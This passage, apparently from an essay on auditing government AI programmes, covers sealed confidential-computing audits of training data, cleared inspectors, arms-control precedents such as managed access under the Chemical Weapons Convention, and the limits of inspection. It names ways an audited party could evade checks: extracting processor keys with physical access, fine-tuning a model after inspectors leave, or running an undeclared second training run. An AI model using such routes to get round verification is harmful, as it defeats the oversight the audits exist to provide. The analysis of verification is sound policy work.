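A developer can also let the inspector's software examine the data and weights inside a sealed computing environment. Some processors, including Nvidia's H100, can encrypt the data they are processing so that even the computer's owner can't normally read it. The processor also signs a statement of exactly which program it is running. Both sides study the audit program beforehand and agree on what it may report, such as the number of messages older than five years. The program then runs and releases only that number.

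This would usually take far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, because the program runs at close to normal speed. Testers could use the same arrangement to try to extract private data from a model, as Feldman's safe harbour would require. Both sides have to trust the maker of the processor, though. In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract secret keys from several processors of this kind. An agency under inspection has physical access to its own computers, so an inspector might insist on supplying the machine, and the agency would then want to destroy the machine's storage. The audit covers only the files the agency loads, so an inspector would need the earlier fingerprint to know that these were the files used in training.

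### Inspectors with clearances

Somebody still has to choose the questions, watch the test and judge the answers. For a classified programme, that person needs a security clearance as well as experience with large models, and few people have both. The government can withdraw a clearance, which gives an auditor a reason not to offend it. A law could reduce this pressure by giving auditors fixed terms and letting them report directly to the congressional committees or the surveillance court. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* suggests outside checkers with a legal duty of secrecy, an arrangement that could also work for companies. The audits that Illinois will require wouldn't show where the data came from.

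Arms control offers a precedent for letting an inspector in without revealing everything. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a member country can demand an inspection of almost any site in another. The host must give the inspectors access within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, but it may protect unrelated secrets under rules known as managed access. It can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit the inspectors to some of the rooms, which they pick at random. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show in other ways that it is complying.

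Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on instruments that would measure plutonium in a sealed container and show only whether it met agreed limits. They never put the system into use. A sealed audit of a training set follows the same idea.

Proposals for international agreements on AI borrow heavily from this tradition. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight such proposals, seven include on-site inspectors and six include short-notice inspections of suspicious places. But the comparison with weapons has limits. A chemical plant can leave residues for years, whereas someone can copy a model's weights to another building in hours and erase the original. Unlike a warhead, a model can also change the day after inspectors leave if engineers fine-tune it, and a fingerprint of the weights would reveal the change only if the inspectors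 came back.

Arms control also depends on reciprocity, because each country accepts inspections to be able to inspect the other. An agency gains nothing comparable by opening its files to an auditor who represents its own citizens, so a legislature would have to compel it, perhaps by withholding money. Even between countries this arrangement is fragile. In the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, no country used its right to demand an inspection. Astral Codex Ten points out that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026.

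All these methods check only the programme that the agency declares. They cannot rule out a second training run on another computer, using data that was never fingerprinted. Inspectors depend mostly on people to reveal such a run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* recommends secure and anonymous channels for reporting secret AI projects, and *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that a leak becomes more likely as more people know about a project. A company racing to build the most powerful model would struggle to keep thousands of employees quiet, but fine-tuning a model on two servers might involve only five people, all of whom could go to prison for talking to a journalist.
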